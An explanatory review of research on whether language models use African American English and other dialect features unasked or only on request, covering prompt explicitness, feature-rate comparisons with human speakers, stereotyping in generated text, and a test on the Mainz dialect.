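# Testing Whether Language Models Use Dialect Features Without Being Asked

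## Dialect features and the question of whether a model uses them unasked

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and people write to them in many varieties of English and other languages. To test how well a model writes in a dialect, researchers have often told it to use that dialect and then compared the output with the language of real speakers. But most users type questions the way they normally write, without asking for a dialect. A model that writes a dialect well on request may still never use it unasked, so finding out whether it does requires a different kind of test.

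A dialect is a variety of a language that belongs to a particular region or social group. Linguists use the word without judging quality. In *African American Vernacular English Is Not Standard English with Mistakes*, Pullum likens calling Tosk a dialect of Albanian to calling the white-tailed deer a kind of deer. One variety, called the standard variety, usually has special status because schools teach it and formal writing favours it. Standard American English is an example. The words, spellings and grammatical patterns that mark a variety are its dialect features.

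People who know only the standard variety of a language tend to hear the features of other varieties as errors. Pullum points out that a French speaker who calls London "Londres" has made no mistake, since that is the city's French name, and argues that the same reasoning applies to two closely related kinds of English. This argument relies on descriptive grammar. *AAL Linguistic Patterns*, an online guide from ORAAL at the University of Oregon, explains that linguists work out a language's rules by observing how speakers use it, whereas school grammar prescribes the forms people ought to use. On the descriptive view, every variety has rules. The Linguistic Society of America's *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997) took this position on African American English (AAE), calling it "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties". The resolution responded to a public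 dispute over the Oakland, California, school board's decision to take its students' AAE into account when teaching them Standard English.

### Four features of African American English

Much of the research on dialect in language models concerns AAE. Some African Americans grow up with it as their native variety and others learn it as a second, according to the *Survey chapter* on AAE in APiCS, the online Atlas of Pidgin and Creole Language Structures. It varies somewhat by region, but its varieties share core grammatical patterns. Four of these patterns often appear in tests of language models. The examples below are from Dunlap and McCoy's *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares the AAE of three models with that of human speakers.

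| Feature | Example in AAE | Standard American English |
|---|---|---|
| Habitual "be" | He be doing too much. | He is always doing too much. |
| Null copula | Your mama a weight-lifter. | Your mama is a weight-lifter. |
| Negative concord | I don't never have no problems. | I don't ever have any problems. |
| Perfective "done" | I done lost my wallet. | I have lost my wallet. |

Habitual "be" marks something that happens repeatedly or as a rule. "He be singing" means that he usually sings, and using it for a man who is singing right now would be a mistake in AAE. APiCS lists "Baptismal pools be behind the choir stands" as grammatical because it generalises over many churches, but lists the same sentence about one particular pool as ungrammatical, because a pool built in one spot cannot be there only from time to time.

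The copula is the verb "to be" when it links a subject to what follows, and AAE speakers can leave it out only in certain places. They do not drop "am", so "I coming over" is not a possible sentence. In *Contraction, Deletion, and Inherent Variability of the English Copula*, Labov (1969) studied the speech of Harlem peer groups and working-class adults. He found that AAE speakers can drop "is" and "are" wherever Standard English speakers can shorten them to "'s" and "'re", and nowhere else. For example, Standard English speakers cannot shorten the final "is" in "He's as nice as he says he is", so AAE speakers cannot drop it.

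In negative concord, several negative words express a single negation instead of canceling out. Perfective "done" before a verb marks the action as complete; APiCS glosses "Bruce done left" as "Bruce has already left".

Some of these features also occur in other dialects. ORAAL describes negative concord as common in many vernacular varieties of American English, and notes that Southern white speakers have a similar "done" and also drop "are", though not "is". So a model that writes "I don't never have no problems" has used a feature of AAE but isn't necessarily writing AAE. A convincing case that it is requires several features used together in the right way.

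### How often and where speakers use them

None of these features appears every time it could. "She a teacher" and "She is a teacher" both occur in AAE, as Green records in *African American English/Predicative noun phrases*, an entry in the same atlas. Labov found that every AAE speaker he studied sometimes dropped the copula and sometimes kept it, including members of close-knit peer groups talking excitedly among themselves. He argued that this variation is part of AAE grammar rather than a momentary slip into Standard English.

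The variation also follows a pattern that linguists have measured. Rickford (2015), in *African American Vernacular English in California*, reviews four decades of this work. In recordings of two young women from Oakland, "is" and "are" were missing after 41% of pronoun subjects ("she") but only 19% of noun subjects ("my sister"). The women also dropped the verb more often before an "-ing" form (65%) than before an adjective (34%). These figures come from only a couple of hundred sentences, but Rickford notes that studies in other cities found much the same ordering.

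How often a speaker uses dialect features also depends on the listener. Researchers interviewed a teenager from East Palo Alto, known in the literature as Foxy Boston, twice, about a year apart. With a Black interviewer she knew, and other neighbourhood teenagers taking part, she left out "is" and "are" in 70% of the places where she could have. With a white graduate student she had not met before, she did so in 40%, and her use of habitual "be" fell from 241 times an hour to 78. Rickford remarks that anyone who had heard only one of these interviews would have had a dramatically different idea of her competence. The same caution applies to language models, whose output also depends on the situation in which a researcher observes them.

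Habitual "be" is probably the feature outsiders most associate with AAE, yet Foxy Boston and another East Palo Alto teenager used it for only 27% of the present-tense habits they talked about. They mostly used the plain present, as in "we crack up". Command of a dialect therefore includes knowing how often to use its features, as well as how to form its sentences correctly. A passage that dropped the copula wherever AAE allows it and used "be" in every habitual sentence would be grammatical, but it would read as an imitation because these speakers do not talk like that.

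Language models have had trouble using dialect features unasked. Duncan (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have sociolinguistic competence?*, had ChatGPT generate a set of imitation research interviews and looked at seven grammatical features that vary in human speech. ChatGPT hardly varied where grammar books condemn one of the two options. It was evidently capable of variation, though, because it alternated between "she said that she would come" and "she said she would come", which are both considered acceptable, and dropped "that" about as often as people do.

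Variable use also means that a stretch of genuine AAE may contain none of the features on a researcher's list. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, drew 100 excerpts of five turns each from recorded interviews with AAE speakers. A linguist checked them for five features, including habitual "be", null copula and negative concord, and found none of the five in 37 excerpts. A single reply without dialect features is therefore very weak evidence about a model. The useful measure is how often the features appear across many replies, compared with the rate among human speakers in a similar situation.

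### How a chat model is made and what it receives

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives, so if it is given a message in AAE, it may write more of the message instead of answering it. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to answer, using examples of requests with suitable replies. In preference optimization, the model trains on pairs of replies to the same request, in which a person or another model has picked the better one, and replies like the preferred one become more likely. Some developers add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. Everything after pretraining is called post-training. Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, follow ten series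 of openly released models through these stages and find that post-training changes how far replies lean toward the user's way of writing.

The prompt is the text that a finished model receives before it writes. It includes the user's message and, in a longer conversation, the earlier messages and replies. It often includes a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the chatbot's developer places before the conversation and that the user normally never sees. An instruction to write in a dialect can appear in the user's messages or in the system prompt. A prompt can also contain a lot of dialect but no instruction about it, because the user writes that way.

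### Asking for a dialect and writing in one

If a researcher tells a model to write in AAE and the output contains habitual "be" and null copulas, the model has followed the instruction, and the researcher can then judge how well it did so.

In an example from Kou and colleagues, a user asks for tips on spending less on theater tickets. The user mentions "my sister, who keep dragging me to the movies" and adds that "the budget been canceled this month". The Standard English version differs only in having "keeps", "has been" and "you" where the user wrote "keep", "been" and "y'all". Nothing in the message is about dialect. The model might answer entirely in Standard English or pick up some of the user's grammar. If it uses AAE features without being told to, that counts as spontaneous use.

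Dunlap and McCoy's paper, published in February 2026, lists the wording of its prompts as a limitation. The prompts "explicitly asked for AAVE", another common name for AAE, and this may have affected how the models used its features. Dunlap and McCoy proposed that future work examine spontaneous use to test ecological validity, which is roughly how far test results carry over to the real situations they are meant to represent. If models use dialect one way on request and another way, or not at all, in conversation, then a finding that they overuse "ain't" when told to write AAE describes behavior that few users will ever see.

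### Understanding, ability and unasked use

It helps to separate three things that a test of dialect may target, since researchers can easily measure one and draw conclusions about another.

One ability is understanding dialect features. A researcher could give a model the sentence "Sue be singing" and ask whether Sue is singing right now. A model that answers yes has misinterpreted the habitual "be". Identifying dialect features in a transcript is a related skill, but a model might label a habitual "be" correctly and still misinterpret it.

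A study can also test whether a model is able to produce the dialect. Explicitly asking for it is a sensible method, because a response in good AAE shows that the model can write it. A failure is harder to interpret, since a differently worded request might have worked better.

The last is producing the dialect unasked, and neither of the others guarantees it. Many people easily understand a dialect they never speak, and Foxy Boston, who clearly had full command of AAE, used much less of it with a stranger. Whether a model should use a dialect unasked is a separate question, and a low rate of unprompted use doesn't settle it.

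Two studies from late 2026 show how much a model's ability to use dialect features can differ from its unasked use of them. Kou and colleagues found that the open model OLMo-2-7B could use AAE features, at least in part, but almost never did so unasked. When asked to reply in the user's variety, it used them at 0.567 times the rate found in authentic AAE writing. In its default replies, given without any instruction about style, the figure was 0.009.

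De Timmerman and colleagues compared how well models recognize AAE features with how often they produce them unasked. They tested three setups: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. Gemini with reasoning was easily the best at recognizing the features, with an F1 score of 0.91, where 1 means finding every instance with no false alarms. The researchers then had each model continue excerpts from the interviews, with instructions that did not mention dialect. Gemini with reasoning produced the least AAE of the three. An automatic classifier found at least one of the five features in 5.0% of its turns, compared with 7.1% for Gemini without reasoning, 7.5% for GPT-4.1 mini and 14% for the human speakers' actual turns.

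The human figure rests on only 100 turns, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The models also received a short Standard English summary of what the next turn should convey, which may have pushed their output toward Standard English. More important, the models were continuing a transcript rather than answering a user. De Timmerman and colleagues chose this format because they suspected that a chat format would bring out the register that companies train their chatbots to use. Their figures show how these models use AAE when writing as one of the people in a conversation, and may not apply to a chatbot replying to an AAE speaker.

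## How openly a prompt can ask for a dialect

Prompt explicitness is how openly a prompt specifies the dialect the model should write in. A prompt can order the model to write AAE, simply be written in AAE, or hint at the dialect in several ways that fall between these two. Explicitness depends on the whole prompt, not on what the researcher intended. The more the model has to infer which variety to use, the less explicit the prompt is.

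### One request at seven degrees of explicitness

Suppose a user writes, "My laptop be shutting off in the middle of meetings, and I ain't got no warranty. What should I do?" A tester can send this message alone or add text before it. The invented prompts below are ordered from most to least explicit in asking for a dialect.

| Degree | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Listing the features | "Use 'be' for things that happen regularly, and use several negative words for one negation," then the message |
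| Naming the dialect | "Answer in African American English," then the message |
| Giving an identity and city | "You are an African American man from Atlanta who repairs computers," then the message |
| Asking for a style match | "Match the user's style," then the message |
| Showing example replies | Two other questions with answers such as "Ain't nothing wrong with the charger. The port just dirty," then the message |
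| Dialect input only | The message alone |
| No dialect cue | "My laptop keeps shutting off in the middle of meetings, and I don't have a warranty. What should I do?" |

When the prompt lists the dialect features, the model only has to apply them. If it writes "them fans be running hot", the tester learns that it can produce the form on instruction, but not whether it associates the form with AAE, because the prompt supplied it. A failure suggests that the model can't produce the form, since the request could hardly be clearer.

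When a prompt names the dialect but not its features, the reply shows which features the model associates with AAE and how heavily it uses them. A reply in Standard English is ambiguous because the model may be unable to produce the dialect or may be avoiding it.

A prompt that gives only a man's identity and city doesn't tell the model which dialect to use. The model has to infer that an African American repairman would use African American English (AAE). If the reply contains AAE, the model has connected the identity with the dialect, which could reflect a stereotype as easily as knowledge. A reply without AAE isn't a mistake, because a real African American repairman might well answer a stranger in Standard English.

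The instruction "Match the user's style" makes the language of the reply part of the task, but the model has to identify what is distinctive about the user's writing. A brief, casual reply could reasonably comply, so a reply without AAE doesn't show that the model failed to detect the dialect. A prompt can instead include example replies in AAE, which give the model a pattern to continue without any instruction about language. If the model replies in AAE, the tester should check that it isn't just reusing phrases from the examples.

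When the prompt contains only the user's AAE message, any AAE in the reply is spontaneous use, and the test is a dialect-input test. A reply without AAE doesn't show that the model can't use the dialect. Sending the same message in Standard English is a no-cue test, which mainly serves as a baseline. If "ain't" appeared as often in these replies as in replies to the AAE message, the user's dialect could not be the reason.

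A tester learns more by comparing versions of the prompt than from any one of them. The tester can measure the effect of the instruction by sending the AAE message with and without "Answer in African American English", and the effect of the user's own language by sending the AAE and Standard English messages without any instruction.

A prompt that names the dialect or lists its features is an explicit request for it, so a test using such a prompt is a requested-dialect test. A prompt that includes an identity, a style instruction or example replies is harder to classify. It doesn't name AAE, but it gives the model a reason to treat dialect as part of its task, so any AAE in the output is not clear evidence of spontaneous use.

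The order ranks prompts by how openly they ask for a dialect, not by how strongly they affect the model. Two example replies in AAE might well change a model's output more than a sentence about Atlanta would.

### Where published prompts fall on the scale

Some prompts state the dialect's grammatical rules. In *DialectLLM*, Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026) built a collection of conversations in nine national varieties of English, including Indian, Irish and Nigerian English, by having models rewrite Standard American dialogues one grammatical rule at a time. Each prompt named the target dialect and gave the rule, a description, a pair of example sentences and comments from human annotators. The researchers worked rule by rule because even strong models tended to fall back on Standard American grammar when explicitly told not to.

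Prompts commonly name the dialect. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) uses a system prompt that describes the model as an assistant who writes in a particular Arabic dialect, then has the model add one utterance to a conversation. A prompt can also specify how much dialect to use. *Finding A Voice* (2025), which explores chatbots that use AAE, has a model translate a chatbot's Standard American English replies into AAE, with different instructions for each of three intensities.

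Dunlap and McCoy used two prompts that differ in how openly they request a dialect. In one, they asked for "250 tweets written in African American Vernacular English". In the other, they told the model that it was an African American person of a given gender from a given city, taking part in an oral sociolinguistic interview, and asked for natural, conversational speech without naming a dialect. They say the prompts "explicitly asked for AAVE", which is accurate for the tweets, but the interview prompt leaves the model to infer the dialect from the speaker's identity. Mentioning a sociolinguistic interview may make the request slightly more explicit, since linguists record these interviews largely to study how people speak, and a model could have learned the association.

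Dunlap and McCoy did not expect the details of their prompts to influence the results much, because neither prompt mentions specific grammatical features. But leaving out features rules out only the most explicit way of asking for a dialect. A model told to write AAE still has to infer which features to use, while a model told that it comes from a certain city also has to infer the dialect.

Kou and colleagues come closest to testing the scale, because they placed several instructions in front of the same 287 requests. One names the dialect: "The user writes in African American English; reply in the same variety." Another is "Match the user's style and register." A third tells the model that it is an assistant from the African American community. They also sent the requests with no instruction, in both dialect and Standard English.

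Many prompts combine degrees of explicitness, and these should be classified by the most explicit one. *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025) showed models two to five authentic examples, then gave them the opening of an interview answer or a social media post and instructed them to complete it in AAE. This prompt counts as naming the dialect, because the model no longer has to infer what the examples have in common. If the model writes convincing AAE, the result can't show whether the name or the examples made the difference.

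A prompt can also mention a dialect without asking for it. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), the basic task is to choose the continuation that best follows a context. One version adds an instruction to treat AAE and Standard American English as equivalent in meaning and to judge only the meaning. This instruction mentions both dialects but gives the model no reason to prefer AAE. Another version puts four solved examples before the question, two with AAE contexts and two with Standard English ones. The correct continuation always matches the dialect of its context. In one example, the context is "I was finna call you later" ("finna" means "going to"), and the correct continuation contains "hadda" rather than "had to". This version never names a dialect, but its examples show the model that it should choose the continuation that matches the context's dialect.

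The prompt that De Timmerman and colleagues used to continue interview transcripts is a borderline case. They describe any AAE features in the output as spontaneous, since the prompt neither mentions dialect nor gives sample continuations. But it does tell the model to "phrase the turn the way the speaker would naturally say it". If that speaker has been using AAE, this comes close to an instruction to match their style. Where an excerpt contained little or no AAE, though, the prompt may have been nearly free of dialect cues.

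A prompt can also explicitly ask for the standard variety. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) converted 2,850 multiple-choice questions into AAE but told the models to explain their answers in Standard American English. A Standard English explanation therefore shows only that the model followed the instruction, and is not evidence of how it would answer an AAE speaker by default.

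### What else changes when the prompt changes

Two prompts that differ in how openly they ask for a dialect usually differ in other ways too, and any of those differences could affect how much dialect the model writes.

**Genre.** Dunlap and McCoy's tweet prompt asks for short, informal posts, and their interview prompt asks for a life story of 4,000 to 5,000 words. People use dialect features at different rates in these two genres. In their human data, "ain't" appeared in about 85 of every 10,000 interview sentences and 242 of every 10,000 tweet sentences. Negative concord was more common in the interviews, at 515 per 10,000 sentences, than in the tweets, at 250. Prompt wording can't explain any of these differences because the data comes from humans, but part of the explanation may be that the interviews and tweets came from different people.

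If a model writes more "ain't" in tweets than in interviews, the reason could be that only the tweet prompt names the dialect, or that tweets contain more "ain't" anyway. Comparing the two prompts can't show which, because they differ in both genre and how openly they ask for the dialect. Separating the two effects would take two more prompts, one asking for tweets by an African American person from a given city without naming a dialect, and one asking for an interview in AAE. Kou and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping the requests the same and changing only the instruction.

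**Racial identity.** Telling a model that it is African American may change its subject matter as well as its grammar. Naming the dialect doesn't avoid this, because "African American English" (AAE) includes the group's name. Even the user's grammar can suggest race. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) covers requests for advice about health, salaries and legal matters, and uses translation into AAE as one cue to race. As its title indicates, the choice of cue can change the conclusion, so a tester can't assume that a stated identity and a message in AAE are interchangeable.

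Kou and colleagues gave the model an African American identity before both the AAE and the Standard English version of each request. Any AAE in the reply to a Standard English request must come from that identity or from the model's default behavior, since the user's message contains none to match.

Al Kautsar and colleagues wrote all their prompts in English. The instructions explicitly named the dialect for the reply, such as Moroccan or Emirati Arabic, but the conversation that the model had to continue was in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written standard across the Arab world. A model that replied in Modern Standard Arabic might be unable to write the dialect, or it might be continuing in the language of the conversation.

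English tests have a milder version of this problem. Researchers normally write instructions in Standard English, so adding "Answer in African American English" makes a prompt more explicit but also adds more Standard English to it. A dialect-input test with no system prompt doesn't have this extra text.

One test in *DialectLLM* has the model complete a conversation by choosing from a list of replies, each in a different dialect. The prompt first tells the model that it is an expert in the target dialect, which it names. It then asks the model to identify the dialect from the conversation, although it has already given the answer. This is a requested-dialect test, but the model can pass it without writing any dialect.

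Oh and colleagues chose this format for practical reasons. Many different replies can suit a dialect, so word overlap with a reference answer is a poor measure of whether a reply does. They also considered language models unreliable judges, because the models often lack the necessary knowledge of dialects. They therefore treat choosing a reply as a stand-in for writing one. The weakness is that the list already contains a suitable reply, so a model that would never write "hadda" can still recognise that it goes with "finna".

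How openly a prompt asks for a dialect doesn't have to depend on whether the model chooses an answer or writes its own. The basic prompt in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* also offers a choice of continuations, but it doesn't name a dialect. Dunlap and McCoy's tweet prompt names the dialect and has the model write freely. In Kou and colleagues' default condition, the model writes freely with no instruction. Only this last condition resembles an ordinary user typing a question, and a high score on either multiple-choice test does not show what the model would write in reply.

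## What models write when asked for a dialect

By 2023, chatbots could produce something like AAE on request, but speakers of the dialect found it unconvincing. In *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation*, Deas, Grieser and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and a smaller model called Flan-T5 translate short texts between Standard English and AAE, in both directions. Four AAE speakers rated the GPT models' AAE as less human-like than the same models' Standard English, and less true to the intended variety. Flan-T5 was the exception, but only after the researchers had trained it for this task on 72 extra texts.

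The Standard English version of one text begins "Since Red is gone, my head is gone". The AAE original leaves out "is" both times. ChatGPT's attempt at AAE begins "Since Red ain't around, my head ain't right". Both clauses are possible in AAE, but ChatGPT replaced two null copulas with the much more conspicuous "ain't".

Ratings can show that speakers find a model's AAE unnatural, but not which features are responsible. To identify those features, researchers have to count how often the model uses each one and compare the counts with human usage.

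### How often models use each feature

Dunlap and McCoy made this comparison for three models released in 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Meta's Llama-3-8B and Google's Gemma-2-27B. The human language came from two collections. The Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL) contains transcripts of 272 interviews with AAE speakers born between 1890 and 2005. TwitterAAE contains posts written mostly in the United States in 2013, and Dunlap and McCoy randomly sampled 110,000 of them. TwitterAAE's creators chose users who seemed likely to use terms associated with AAE, so some of the writers may not be native speakers.

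Each model was supposed to write 1,000 interviews and 750 batches of 250 tweets, or about 187,500 tweets. Only the tweet prompt named the dialect. The output fell well short of the plan. Llama's tweets came to 39,317 sentences and Gemma's to 66,396. The interviews were supposed to be at least 4,000 words long, but Llama's and Gemma's averaged about 4,000 characters, compared with about 24,000 characters for the human interviews.

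Dunlap and McCoy wrote programs to detect seven features: habitual "be", null copula, negative concord, perfective "done", "ain't", double comparatives such as "more happier", and multiple modals such as "might can". Their feature rate is the share of sentences that contain a given feature, so it depends partly on sentence length. The table gives the tweet results for the five most common features, per 10,000 sentences.

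| Feature | Human tweets | Gemma | Llama | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual "be" | 44.1 | 35.8 | 4.3 | 87.9 |
| Null copula | 254.6 | 98.3 | 254.3 | 254.8 |
| Perfective "done" | 13.5 | 13.4 | 66.1 | 3.3 |
| "Ain't" | 242.3 | 201.8 | 880.5 | 116.3 |
| Negative concord | 249.8 | 71.7 | 267.3 | 205.0 |

Each model overused some dialect features and underused others. Llama used "ain't" more than three times as often as the human writers and perfective "done" almost five times as often, but it used habitual "be" only a tenth as often. GPT-4o-mini used habitual "be" twice as often as the human writers, but "ain't" about half as often and "done" a quarter as often. Telling Llama to use more dialect might therefore bring its use of habitual "be" closer to the human rate while pushing its use of "ain't" even further above it.

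Gemma was closest to the human writers on three of the five features, but it used negative concord less than a third as often as they did. Double comparatives and multiple modals were too rare for much comparison, with only one example of each in Gemma's tweets.

The models made different errors in the interviews. All three underused habitual "be", which appeared in 29.7 of every 10,000 human sentences but only 4.9 of Gemma's, 13.5 of Llama's and 11.4 of GPT-4o-mini's. They also underused negative concord. Gemma and Llama overused "ain't", at 253.9 and 159.4 per 10,000 sentences against a human rate of 85.2, while GPT-4o-mini used it in only seven of 97,874 sentences (0.7 per 10,000). The null copula detector flagged 633.5 of every 10,000 GPT-4o-mini sentences, compared with 354.7 for the human speakers. The GPT-4o-mini figure needs particular caution because the detector misclassified about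 4% of sentences in a hand-checked sample, or about 400 per 10,000, which is more than the entire human rate.

GPT-4o-mini thus overused habitual "be" in tweets and underused it in interviews. Any claim that the model overuses or avoids the feature needs to specify the kind of text and what the prompt asked for.

Dunlap and McCoy conclude that the models tend to underuse AAE features, which fairly describes most of their results. Across both kinds of text, the model's rate was below the human rate in 31 of 42 comparisons, above it in eight and practically identical in three. But the largest gap in the study came from Llama overusing "ain't" in tweets.

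Some of their more specific statements don't match their tables. They write that Llama used habitual "be" only 14% as often as people did, but the tables give 10% for tweets and 46% for interviews. They say Llama underused negative concord and perfective "done", which is true of its interviews but not its tweets. They also say all three models used null copula in tweets less often than people did, but this is true only of Gemma. The other two matched the human rate almost exactly.

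Dunlap and McCoy's check on the human data also has weaknesses. They drew ten random samples of 2,000 sentences, by their account from CORAAL, and found similar feature rates in each. But "ain't" and negative concord are about equally common in these samples, as they are in the tweets, while in the CORAAL interviews negative concord is six times as common as "ain't". The samples may therefore have come from the tweets instead. In any case, repeated sampling from one collection can only show that the collection is large enough. Speakers from other places might use the features at different rates, and Dunlap and McCoy note that CORAAL covers only part of the country.

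Open models tested later in 2026 also underused dialect features on request. When Kou and colleagues asked models to reply in the user's variety, Tülu-3-8B used AAE features at 0.588 times the authentic rate and OLMo-3-7B at 0.411 times. These figures average over several features and cannot exceed 1, so they would not show overuse like Llama's of "ain't".

### Which subjects the features go with

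A model can match the human rate of a feature and still use it in sentences where speakers rarely do. Dunlap and McCoy therefore examined the grammatical subjects used with "ain't", habitual "be", perfective "done" and null copula. For each feature, they took the ten subjects people used most often with it and checked how often the models used the same combinations.

In tweets, GPT-4o-mini used habitual "be" with "people" at a rate of 0.018, compared with 0.007 for the human writers. Although it doubled the overall rate of habitual "be", it never used the feature with "he", "she" or "you", which were all among the ten most common subjects in the human tweets. It therefore produced no sentences like "he be working", the pattern textbooks use to illustrate the feature. Of the ten subjects, Gemma and Llama used habitual "be" only with "I".

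The interviews show a similar mismatch for null copula. None of the models left out the verb after "he", "she" or "they", although the human speakers did so regularly. Much of GPT-4o-mini's apparent overuse came after "it" and "that", where it used the feature about three times and four times as often as people did, respectively. The words detected before a missing "is" or "are" in the human speech also include "me" and "him", which are odd subjects for those verbs. The detector may have been counting phrases such as "made me happy", so these results are less reliable than those for habitual "be".

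Dunlap and McCoy write that the models avoided "ain't" after "I" and "it", where people use it most, but in the interviews only GPT-4o-mini did. Gemma used "ain't" with "it" about eight times as often as the human speakers, and Llama more than five times as often. Both used "ain't" with "I" at close to the human rate.

### How much the prompts may have mattered

Dunlap and McCoy expected the details of their prompts to matter little, because neither prompt names a grammatical feature. This seems to conflict with their discussion of future work, where they write that explicitly asking for AAVE may have affected how the models used dialect features.

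The first statement is true only if differently worded requests for the same kind of text produce similar feature rates. Testing this would require several prompts for AAE tweets, perhaps one that says "Black English" instead of "African American Vernacular English", or one that leaves out the instruction to be informal. Dunlap and McCoy used one prompt for tweets and one for interviews, so we can't tell from their data how much the wording mattered.

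The wording of the tweet prompt may have made "ain't" more likely, even without mentioning it. The prompt describes the writer as a "casual Twitter user" and suggests topics such as music, sports and funny observations, and either detail could have this effect. It also asks for 250 tweets in a single reply. Because the model's earlier tweets become part of the text it continues, a few early uses of "ain't" could make later ones more likely, which may explain some of Llama's excess.

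Deas and colleagues used "African American Vernacular English" in their prompts because the GPT models assigned it a higher probability than "African American Language", and earlier research had linked more probable prompts to better performance.

The "ain't" figures for GPT-4o-mini also suggest that the prompt had an effect. The human rate was 2.8 times as high in tweets as in interviews, while GPT-4o-mini's rate was more than 160 times as high. Genre probably explains part of that jump, but naming AAE very likely contributed too.

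The second statement requires the same model, writing the same kind of text, to use dialect features at a different rate when the prompt doesn't ask for AAE. The obvious test is to request 250 casual tweets without mentioning dialect or race, but Dunlap and McCoy did not include this condition. Kou and colleagues found a gap between OLMo-2-7B's requested and default replies, which supports the statement for a different model.

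Both statements could be true, since asking for AAE might have a large effect even if the exact wording of the request has very little. They would conflict only if Dunlap and McCoy meant by the first that the prompt has no effect at all.

### Stereotypes in requested dialect

Dunlap and McCoy also read ten interviews and 250 tweets generated by each model to examine their content. They found little to object to in the tweets' topics, but the interviews repeatedly described absent fathers, poverty and street violence, with basketball or the military as a way out. One speaker in a Llama interview calls the neighbourhood "tough" and adds, "Lots of poverty, gangs, crime." Some interviews also expressed pride in Black history or described mentoring young people.

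The models told these stories in an upbeat tone. On an automatic sentiment scale from -1 to 1, GPT-4o-mini's sentences averaged 0.260 and the human sentences 0.135. Gemma and Llama scored only slightly above the human average. Dunlap and McCoy describe the models' stories as melodrama, with stock characters and tidy lessons.

The request for a dialect may not have caused the stereotyped stories. The models wrote them when prompted for an interview about an African American person's life, with no mention of AAE. The tweet prompt, which does name the dialect, produced few such themes. Much of the grammar in the quoted interviews is also ordinary Standard English, such as "We didn't have much, but we had each other" in one of Gemma's. The models seem to have portrayed a Black speaker largely through biography.

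A better test would give the models the same prompt with a white speaker and count how often the people in CORAAL bring up the same subjects. Some real speakers did grow up poor, so a model that never mentioned poverty would also be inaccurate. The similarity of the generated lives is a more telling problem. Dunlap and McCoy found that the stories within each model's output were substantially similar, with many phrases recurring across them.

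*Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (Fleisig, Smith and colleagues, 2024) provides earlier evidence from speakers' judgments. The researchers collected informal messages in ten varieties of English, including AAE, Jamaican English, Singaporean English, and the standard American and British varieties. GPT-3.5 replied to the messages twice, once when told only to respond and once when told to "match the sender's dialect, formality, and tone". GPT-4 replied only under the second instruction. Native speakers of each variety then rated 879 examples on five-point scales for qualities such as comprehension, stereotyping and formality. About half were GPT-3.5's replies to the plain instruction, which leaves roughly 220 attempts at matching from each model, or about 22 per variety.

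Telling GPT-3.5 to match the sender lowered ratings of how well it had understood the message by 6% and raised ratings of stereotyping by 9%. Formality fell by 14%, as it should when the messages are informal. These figures are averages over all ten varieties, and the changes were similar for the eight nonstandard ones.

When both models were told to match the dialect of the messages, speakers rated GPT-4's comprehension 10% higher than GPT-3.5's and found it warmer and friendlier. But its stereotyping ratings were also 18% higher, and its formality was 20% lower. Using a more capable model therefore did not remove the stereotyping, and may have made it worse because the model imitated the dialect more strongly.

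That explanation is uncertain because Fleisig and colleagues didn't test GPT-4 without the instruction, so its plain replies might have seemed just as stereotyped. The increase from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was also larger for the two standard varieties (39%) than for the other eight (14%). Perhaps GPT-4 exaggerated whatever style it received, including a Londoner's on Reddit. The ratings alone can't confirm this, and the researchers didn't report how many dialect features the matching replies contained.

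In the speakers' comments, one Singaporean found the "super exaggerated Singlish" in a reply "slightly cringeworthy", and an AAE speaker was "somewhat disturbed" by the idea of chatbots reproducing the dialect. Others liked what they read, including a Nigerian speaker who was glad that ChatGPT was "almost thinking and responding like people like me". Speakers commented at the end of a survey that mixed plain and matching replies, so not all of the comments are about imitation.

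*Finding A Voice* examined the amount of dialect more directly by having a model rewrite chatbot replies in AAE at three intensities. According to De Timmerman and colleagues' summary of the results, AAE-speaking evaluators rated text chatbots less favourably as the density of AAE features rose. So raising a model's feature rates to human levels would not necessarily please speakers of the dialect. They may object to a machine using AAE at all, or to the way it does so.

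### A dialect that models barely know

The models in these studies could produce many AAE forms, but for a smaller dialect, even a direct request may fail. In *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect*, Bui, Mager and colleagues (2026) tested twelve open models on Meenzerisch, the endangered dialect of the German city of Mainz. They digitized a 1966 dictionary to obtain 2,351 dialect words with Standard German definitions, and used 1,851 of them in the tests.

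In one task, the prompt gave a definition, named the Mainz dialect and asked for the matching word. For "hunger", for example, the answer is "Schimmes". The models were right 0.56% of the time on average. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, got 28 of 1,851 words right (1.51%). On the same task with English words and definitions, the average was 58.77%.

More explicit prompts did not help. Bui and colleagues gave Llama-3.3 70B five example words with their definitions, and its accuracy went from 1.03% to 1.24%, a difference that could easily be chance. They then had another model work out rules for converting between the dialect and Standard German. With those rules in the prompt, accuracy fell to 0.76%, which could also be chance. Spelling out a rule may be enough for a model to apply it in AAE, but no general rule about sounds or endings will lead a model to "Schimmes" if it has never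 learned the word.

An answer counted only if it was identical to the dictionary's entry, so a model could have lost points for a valid synonym or a different spelling. Meenzerisch has no single accepted spelling, and even its name has a variant, "Määnzerisch". A model could also have lost points for not knowing a word that few people in Mainz still use.

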